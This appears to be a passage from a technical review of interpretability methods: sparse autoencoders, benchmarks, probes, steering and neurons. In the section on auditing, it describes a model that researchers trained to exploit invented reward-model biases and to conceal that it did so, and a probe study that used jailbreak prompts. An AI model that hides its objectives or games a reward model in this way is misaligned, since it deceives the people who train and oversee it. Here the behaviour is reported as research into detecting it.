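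To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part of its direction that now belongs to a new latent. They therefore measured how much the old latents' directions differed between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference expected along random directions.

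On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was by far the largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero even with 65,536. In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary came to fire on stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

Widening a dictionary therefore tends to reduce hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error, but increase absorption, which comes from the pressure towards sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their smallest groups are in effect narrow dictionaries, so hedging increases. Chanin and colleagues nearly cancelled the two errors in a toy example by giving the smaller group less weight in the loss, though they do not expect one setting to cancel them for every feature. On Gemma, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight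 of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs.

### A wrongly chosen L0

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. Suppose an SAE has two latents for two perpendicular features, A and B, but a TopK limit of k = 1. It sees A alone, B alone and both together equally often. With the correct directions, it can reconstruct only one feature when both are present, and the average squared error is 1/3. If the latent for A learns the direction 0.85A + 0.53B instead, the error falls to about 0.13. With k = 2, the correct directions would give no error, so the limit on L0 alone causes the mixing.

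An L0 that is too high causes false positives. If k exceeds the number of features present, TopK can fill the remaining places with latents that respond only to interference. *SynthSAEBench* reports that raising L0 on artificial data increases recall but lowers precision.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the right L0 because it favours the wrong directions in the example and usually keeps falling as L0 rises. Concepts that researchers can label are more useful. On the first-letter task, *A is for Absorption* found that latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. Researchers can make the same comparison for their own concepts, but the results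 also varied from letter to letter, so one L0 may not suit every latent.

Comparing the latents' directions may also help detect mixed features without labels. In the example with A and B, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.53, although the features are perpendicular. If directions overlap much more at one L0 than at others, the latents at that L0 may be mixing features. This is only a hint, since a network's own features may overlap too.

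### SAEBench and SynthSAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built *SAEBench* to compare dictionaries for real language models. Its tests include probing with a few latents, RAVEL, description scores and absorption on the first-letter task. In two others, researchers ablate latents for a concept and measure the effect. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they ablate the latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and check whether probes for other classes still work. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), they train a probe on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then ablate the latents for gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

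*SynthSAEBench* supplies artificial activations that are closer to what researchers expect in a language model than activations built from independent features. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present in each activation. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a narrower feature can occur only with the broader one above it, and features directly below the same broader one never occur together. Features are also correlated in other ways, and their frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%. The data are much less crowded than those of Korznikov and colleagues, and by the same rough calculation, an absent feature almost never gives as high a reading as a present one.

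SAEs for this benchmark have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the data has true features, because a real network probably also has more features than any dictionary has latents. Matryoshka SAEs detected features best, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, despite their poor reconstruction. Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged an F1 score of 0.97.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which replace the encoder with a step-by-step search, had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The search had evidently used the overlap between directions to reduce reconstruction error. This result supports Bricken and colleagues' argument for a weak encoder, but it comes from one search method and does not rule out better ones.

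### Whether benchmark scores track the truth

In May 2026, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench* to test whether *SAEBench* scores reflect how well a dictionary has recovered the true features. He trained 35 dictionaries, of five types and at seven values of L0, and created artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tasks. He added a perfect dictionary, which had the first 4,096 true directions and exactly correct activations. He also added three degraded versions of a trained dictionary, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled.

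A valid score should rank the perfect dictionary first, but at SCR's standard setting of 10 ablated latents, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than the perfect one. Chanin also computed the rank correlation between each score and how closely a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents ablated but −0.64 with 500, where better dictionaries tended to score worse. For TPP with 10 latents, it was −0.03. As a control, he ran TPP on features too rare for the dictionaries to have learned, and the correlation was 0.42.

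Probing did better, with a correlation for single features of 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary scored above 0.99, although their average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing with 16 latents can therefore rule out a bad dictionary but hardly distinguishes between good ones. Chanin could not check RAVEL or description scores in this way, because artificial features have no meaning in language.

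A score can also be too noisy to use. Chanin evaluated the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. He calculated that two single scores for one-latent probing must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between fully trained and frozen-decoder dictionaries on Gemma was 0.03, so establishing it required averaging over several runs. For TPP with 50 latents ablated, the minimum difference was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. For a version of the probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, it was only 0.004.

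SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents ablated also fell as training continued, which would imply that less training produces a better dictionary. Chanin advises against using either test. The result also weakens the evidence for reweighting Matryoshka SAEs, some of which came from TPP. *Feature Hedging* had already reported that TPP and SCR favoured different weights, but could not explain why.

Even the better scores were poor at detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored highest for each seed. Someone who trains each variant once and picks the one with the highest score may therefore be choosing a lucky seed rather than a better variant.

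### From artificial data to real networks

*SynthSAEBench* presents its data as a lower bound on difficulty. The data are sparse sums of directions, as SAEs assume, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real network. This argument holds only if the data are not otherwise harder than real activations. Random directions could make them harder, because they are chosen without regard to which features occur together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, training arranged the directions to limit interference, and training a language model may do the same.

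Success on artificial data is even weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or how much their directions overlap. Some features may occupy a surface with several dimensions rather than a single direction. The artificial data contain no such features, so they cannot show how a dictionary would handle them.

Researchers can at least vary the assumptions and see which results hold. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the features' correlations, frequencies and strengths, and the depth of the trees, Matryoshka SAEs still generally recovered features best and Matching Pursuit SAEs still reconstructed best. But SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial model at the standard setting, so nobody can say how well SCR works on a real network without knowing which variant that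 network resembles.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that their results carry over to language models because they reproduce patterns seen there, such as the strong performance of Matryoshka SAEs and the effect of L0 on precision and recall. This is some support, but different assumptions might produce the same patterns. Some of the language model evidence is also based on *SAEBench* scores, which Chanin's later tests cast doubt on.

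Absorption is better supported than most of these results, because the spelling experiments showed it in a real model and ablation confirmed it. The evidence for hedging in language models is less direct. When new latents are added to a dictionary, the existing ones shift as the theory predicts, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tested this only on models with up to about 2 billion parameters and dictionaries with up to about 65,000 latents.

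## Comparing dictionaries with probes and other supervised methods

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by whether it helps more with a practical task than a simpler tool, usually a probe.

### How researchers train and check a probe

To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples and record an activation x for each one, often at the last token. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

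p(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. This is logistic regression. A still simpler method, difference in means, takes the average activation of the positive examples, subtracts that of the negative ones, and uses the result as w. Researchers usually score a probe on new examples by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

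A probe with a high score may have memorised which label goes with which word, if the same words occur in the training and test examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. They give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can only score well by memorising the labels. Suppose a complex probe for parts of speech is 97% accurate on the real task and 92% accurate on its control task, while a simpler probe is 95% accurate on the real task and 70% accurate on the control. The simpler probe is better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, because it is less able to memorise labels.

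A probe may also find information that the model never uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) therefore remove what the probe finds and observe whether the model's predictions change. With w scaled to length 1, removing one direction gives

x′ = x − (w·x)w

After researchers remove the direction a probe found, a new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they repeat the removal until no linear probe does better than guessing. For comparison, they also remove the same number of random directions. If removing the probe directions changes the model's predictions much more, the model was probably using the property. Researchers likewise use ablation to test whether a model uses the features in a dictionary, with random controls for comparison.

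A probe needs labelled examples, sometimes only a hundred or so, and tests only for the property that was labelled. Dictionary learning works without labels, but training can take billions of tokens and produces thousands or millions of latents that someone then has to interpret. Researchers who have labels can also combine the two methods by training a probe on a dictionary's latents instead of on the model's activations.

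### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, judging whether one sentence implies another, and telling human text from ChatGPT's. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

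For an SAE probe, they measured how much each latent's average activity differed between positive and negative training examples. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to those. If a few latents capture a concept, this restriction should make the probe less likely to pick up accidental patterns when the training data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested four difficult conditions:

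- As few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- Wrong labels on up to half of the training examples.
- Test prompts that differed from the training prompts, for example because they were in another language.

Someone who tries many SAE probes and reports the one with the best test score will sometimes beat a baseline by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated two practitioners. One could choose among five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and the other could also choose SAE probes. The researchers compared test scores only after each practitioner had picked the method with the best validation score.

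With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but they brought no meaningful improvement. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or the test prompts differ from the training prompts, so in those two conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both.

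An SAE probe can fail when the prompts change. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all, which the researchers could not have predicted from its English examples.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used a single dataset and took each latent's highest activation in the prompt, so its probes could detect information spread over many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same approach to 60 datasets, and SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But the share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used the whole prompt, learning how much weight to give each token. More than half of the apparent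 advantage therefore came from comparing probes that used the whole prompt with probes that used a single token.

These results are about how useful dictionaries are, and they are weaker evidence about whether latents match real features. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Harmful intent and the Google DeepMind decision

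In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test that was closer to a real safety application. They trained probes to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals. Others quoted a harmful request but asked for something harmless, such as the number of words in it. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless alterations that had not appeared in training.

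Probes on a few dictionary latents generalised worse than an ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers had expected them to capture the essential concepts and ignore accidental differences between the datasets. The ordinary probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.99 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did nearly as well as the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap.

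Part of the problem was that the dictionary's reconstruction, x̂, left out information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on x̂ instead of x, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues could not determine why the latents performed badly. "Harmful intent" may combine so many concepts that even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to represent it. The dictionary may also lack some of the relevant concepts, or it may represent accidental patterns as clearly as relevant ones, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the right latents.

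The team decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs. It did not think its own result was enough to justify this, but other groups had reported similar failures on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. SAEs had beaten good baselines mostly on narrow or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and advised researchers who continued with them to work on known flaws such as absorption instead of improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The team kept SAEs as one tool among others, and Google DeepMind still published Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

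### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries with supervised methods on steering as well as detection. It tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them written by GPT-4o mini to include the concept. The supervised methods learned from these examples, while the SAE method used the latent whose description supplied the concept.

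In the detection test, methods had to distinguish new texts with the concept from texts without it, including some that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

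score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing the concept into an answer that ignores the instruction. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
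| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction that has to work for both detection and steering.

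The SAE scored lower on detection mostly because its latents had bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the latent, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap to the best method. They acknowledge that the published descriptions often name particular words and miss more abstract meanings. The detection test is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. Synthetic texts about a concept evidently share a lot of vocabulary, so a high score is weak evidence that a method has found the concept inside the model.

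Better detection did not lead to better steering. Using labels to choose the latent left the steering score about the same, and linear probes detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than latents did. To see one way this can happen, suppose an activation has two entries, x = (c + n, n), where c is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated variation. The best probe uses w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first leaves c. But the model represents the concept along (1, 0), so steering along w also changes the second entry, which is unrelated to the concept. Difference in means gives the direction (1, 0) if n has the same average with and without the concept, which may be why it steered better than the probes.

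Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each tag, they looked for latents that were active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag but seldom active in other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that did poorly on a separate measure of their effect on the output. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

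For several of the sites, these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better. The comparison with LoRA is generous to the latents, because LoRA's score came from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with AxBench's descriptions, so LoRA might have too. The 50 best pairs are also not typical of the dictionary, and finding them took labelled data, so the SAE lost its advantage of not needing any.

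The study does support the latents in another way, because steering became only modestly worse when Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents only by the text that activates them, without measuring their effect on the output. So for well-matched latents, a label based on the input is often a good guide to the effect. Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend the method for products, and describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model.

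### Concepts that nobody has labelled

All these comparisons start with a named concept and labelled examples, conditions that should favour a probe. But a researcher who does not know why a model misbehaves has no labels to train a probe on, so a dictionary's losses on labelled tasks do not count against using it in that case. Even with labels, a probe returns one direction that combines everything separating the two groups, whereas a dictionary can list several possible reasons for the difference.

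To find what distinguishes two groups of text, researchers rank a dictionary's latents by how much their activity differs between the groups and read the descriptions of those at the top. Each description is a hypothesis, for example about what front-page headlines have in common. Smith and colleagues count generating hypotheses from labelled text among the few promising uses of SAEs. The hypotheses need testing on new text, since some latents will differ by chance.

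This procedure uncovered a flaw in the Google DeepMind team's data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other accidental differences before training any probe. They doubt they would have noticed the missing questions with linear probes alone. The correction also helped the ordinary probe they later compared with the SAE, so the comparison understates what the dictionary contributed.

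Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find flaws in datasets. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent for full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts usually ended with a full stop, while many of the human ones ended with a space. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent often fired on ungrammatical sentences labelled as grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 CoLA sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

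Ordinary probes, which are simpler, could also find both problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a probe for ChatGPT text on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. A probe for grammar also picked out mislabelled sentences. However, they ran these checks after the latents had revealed the problems, and confirming a known flaw is easier than noticing it. The grammar latent also classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately than the probe, which was trained on the faulty labels.

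### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A test that Anthropic researchers created in 2025 comes closer to real discovery, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending doctors. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor has to find the common cause of the odd behaviour.

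Later work by Bricken and others at Anthropic gave this task to an AI agent with access to an SAE. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent could succeed when the SAE's training data included the documents about the study, but failed when it didn't. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a way to search its training data.

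Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with a new agent and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for the idea that these habits exploit a reward model's errors. When the agent could search the pretraining data, it often found the invented study almost at once. An auditor with access to the right training data may therefore need no interpretability tool. The agent did worse when it had data from all stages of training, because it mostly searched the later stages and the study was in the first.

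### Natural language autoencoders

The same paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, introduces a method that needs no labels and produces text instead of latents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The second reads only the description and produces a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average of

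‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

This is the same reconstruction error used for SAEs, but with a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of active latents. Training produced nonsense when the two models started as plain copies, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of text passages written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. Explained variance rose from about 0.3 or 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

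In the audit, agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no training data identified the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found mentions of known reward model biases in the NLA's descriptions of the activations.

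This is a real advantage on a task where SAEs failed, but at least 85% of attempts were still unsuccessful. The NLA also started with more information than the SAE, because it began as a copy of the model under audit, whose weights already contained what that model had learned about the invented study. The SAE learned only from activations on general text. An NLA at a later layer never mentioned reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also changed the grading instructions to give more credit for evidence from a model's activations, after finding that the earlier version gave too little. Adding an NLA raised the agent's success rate when the agent could search the data from all stages of training, but not when it could search only the pretraining data.

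The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain invented details. For the opening line of a poem about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. For a passage on Korean history, another named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which a false detail on the right subject can still improve. Deleting false but related statements from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, although deleting true statements damaged it most. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, so longer training may not solve the problem.

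Claims in the descriptions were more often true when they concerned the general subject rather than specifics, or when they recurred across several nearby tokens. Researchers can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but they need other evidence for a claim about what the model was computing. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. In another case, they used SAE latents to check an NLA's account of why the model had ignored a calculator's wrong answer.

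An SAE or probe applies a few simple operations to an activation, whereas an NLA is a full language model that could add inferences of its own. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which takes too much compute to run on every token of a long conversation. Anthropic has not replaced SAEs with NLAs, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and presents a new variant.

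### Which method to start with

The choice of method depends mainly on what the researchers already know. If they can name the concept and collect labelled examples, they should train a linear probe, apply it to the whole prompt if the evidence may be spread out, and test it on unfamiliar data. If they want the model to express a known concept, they should try prompting first and then fine-tuning. A dictionary is worth using for either purpose only if it beats these methods on data not used to choose the latent.

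If researchers have two groups of text but don't know what separates them, they can compare latents between the groups and read the texts that a simple probe scores highest. If they know only that a model behaves oddly, they should search its training data if they have access to it, and otherwise use a dictionary or an NLA to suggest causes. Once one of these methods suggests a concept, they can collect labelled examples of it, train a probe, and intervene to test whether the model uses the concept.

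## Comparing dictionaries with neurons

The network's own neurons are another alternative to a dictionary, and using them requires no labels or training. They did very badly in the 2023 rater study, but the model in that study had one layer and only 512 neurons. In 2026, several groups reported much better results for neurons in larger models, but other researchers disputed how much those results mean.

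### Where to read the neurons

An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and an output with 4,096 entries. When a neuron fires, the layer multiplies the neuron's activity by a fixed list of 4,096 weights and adds the result to its output. The neuron's contribution is a single number before this step, but afterwards it affects nearly all 4,096 entries, which also contain the contributions of other neurons. A researcher who wants to keep this contribution and ablate the rest needs to keep only one neuron before the step, but thousands of output entries after it.

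The neurons also have a privileged basis, whereas the layer's output, which goes straight into the residual stream, does not. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier circuit studies used the entries of this output as their neuron baseline. Those comparisons therefore do not show whether latents beat neurons.

Neurons in Llama and Qwen models also differ from those in the one-layer transformer, because each one multiplies two weighted sums of the layer's input:

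neuron = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. If g is 3 and u is 2, the neuron's value is about 5.7, and if u is −2, it is about −5.7. When the value is negative, the neuron adds its output weights with their signs reversed. Different inputs can make a neuron positive or negative, so researchers often describe the two sides separately and call them poles. A layer with 14,336 neurons has 28,672 poles.

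### Neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons could form circuits as small as those made of latents. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", or "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". For each of four sentence templates, the researchers selected the neurons or latents with the largest estimated effects across 300 pairs of sentences. They then set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. The latents came from Llama Scope, a published suite with 32,768 latents for each layer's MLP output. A dictionary's reconstruction error could also be included in the circuit if its estimated effect was large enough.

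Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output entries, and only somewhat larger than circuits made of latents. The remaining difference came from the method of estimating each unit's effect.

Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, as Li and Subramani did for their circuits. This method averages a unit's slope over several points between two inputs. It takes a backward pass for each point, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. A newer method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It holds part of each nonlinear step constant at its value on the current input, so that the rest is linear. SiLU, for instance, multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the curve is flat there, so using the ordinary slope would give a contribution of zero. With σ(x) held at 0.22, the slope is 0.22,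 and multiplying it by −1.28 gives the correct contribution of −0.28.

RelP also halves the slopes wherever the network multiplies two values. If the values are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but with ordinary slopes each would get a credit of 12, or 24 in total. With halved slopes, each gets 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. (A neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice.) RelP improved the results only slightly for latents on the MLP outputs and not at all for those on the residual stream. Dictionaries therefore had an advantage over neurons with integrated gradients but not with RelP. The better estimates cannot have inflated the scores directly, because Arora and colleagues tested every circuit by ablating units in the original model.

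Li and Subramani, by contrast, found neuron circuits about ten times as large as latent circuits. Their use of integrated gradients may explain part of the difference, but they also studied other tasks, a smaller model and different dictionaries. Arora and colleagues report supporting results on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and neurons also did well when the researchers selected them without paired sentences. Still, subject-verb agreement is one simple, very common piece of grammar. A small circuit is also not necessarily interpretable, since each of its 200 neurons could respond to many other things.

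### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues tested whether such neurons are interpretable by asking the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers had earlier used cross-layer transcoders to trace this question through a different model, and found separate groups of latents for the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

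RelP identified 257 neurons with a large enough effect on the answer. The researchers picked out 23 whose automated descriptions, written for an earlier project, were particularly meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that the Anthropic team had found. Multiplying a group's activity by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

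One neuron fires on the word "is" in questions about state capitals. For most of the 50 such questions tested, changing only this neuron's activity could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions are good evidence that some neurons carry identifiable steps of the reasoning. They are weaker evidence that researchers understand the circuit, because 234 of the 257 neurons are not in the six groups. Arora and colleagues also knew which groups to look for and chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

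### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the broadest claim for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He had earlier helped propose superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons and started OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He now argues that researchers misread the evidence, and that they can study most neurons directly without first training a dictionary.

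His alternative explanation is recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron adds new meanings related to those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would call the neuron polysemantic.

Under superposition, researchers who know one of a neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others, so they would have to separate the features before studying them. The meanings are related under recursive generalisation, however, and their relation helps explain what the neuron does.

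Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network with the neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts. He now believes this neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Another well-known circuit appeared to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

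He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judges 99% to 100% of those in the retrained one easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as a single one for many kinds of car, but these did not mix unrelated things. If this holds up, having too few neurons does not by itself make a network combine unrelated concepts.

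Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In small sets that he examined more closely, considering only strong activity, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

These percentages depend on how the auditors treat weak activity. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activity extends to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, for illustration, that such a neuron fires strongly on 100 tokens, 95 of them about the ship, and weakly on 1,900 tokens, 380 of them about the ship. The label "Titanic" fits 95% of the strong activity but only 24% of all activity. An auditor who counts steam engines as a related offshoot would still give the neuron one main job, but an auditor who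 wants a label to cover all the activity would not.

Auditors must also decide whether to define strong activity by percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's maximum, and whether equivalent idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata prefers to adapt these choices to each neuron and warns against treating the percentages as precise. This flexibility may help a researcher understand a particular neuron, but it makes the 90% figure hard to compare with other studies' figures.

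Poor tools can also make a neuron look polysemantic. The *Titanic* neuron fires where the word "boat" is likely to come next, but it appeared to have unrelated functions because the tool analysed only the preceding text. Another neuron fired on words with "pr", strings of base64 and some Bengali text. According to *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, Cammarata decoded the base64 and found "pr" words there too.

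### Objections and later evidence

The essay contrasts the 90% for Qwen3-32B with OpenAI's 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *I Can See Everything* objects that the two figures are not directly comparable. The models and tools differ, and a good score for an automated description is a different criterion from having one main job.

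Cammarata has also re-examined GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that, using modern AI tools, he now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, and the neurons are the same ones as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come entirely from the new tools and criterion. Separating their effects would require applying both criteria with the same tools.

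Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he does not think the essay significantly changes the big picture of interpretability.

A loose criterion is a problem because people readily find a pattern even in the top examples of random directions, as the annotators in the BERT study did. An auditor who looks for a pattern in the top examples may therefore find one for nearly any direction. A stricter test is to write the description first, then use it to predict the neuron's activity on new inputs. The pool tables and snail shells test the description of the V-shape neuron in this way, provided that Cammarata settled on it before he saw those images.

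Nanda also doubts that understanding part of what each neuron does would let researchers be sure they had the complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a dangerous plan only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This objection applies equally to latents.

Many people outside interpretability reacted with more enthusiasm than researchers in the field. One OpenAI employee suggested that the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. *I Can See Everything* calls the work a solid contribution but argues that it does not show that interpretability will soon be solved. Cammarata himself says the idea that studying neurons might be most of what researchers need is highly speculative. His minimum claim is that neurons should be among their tools.

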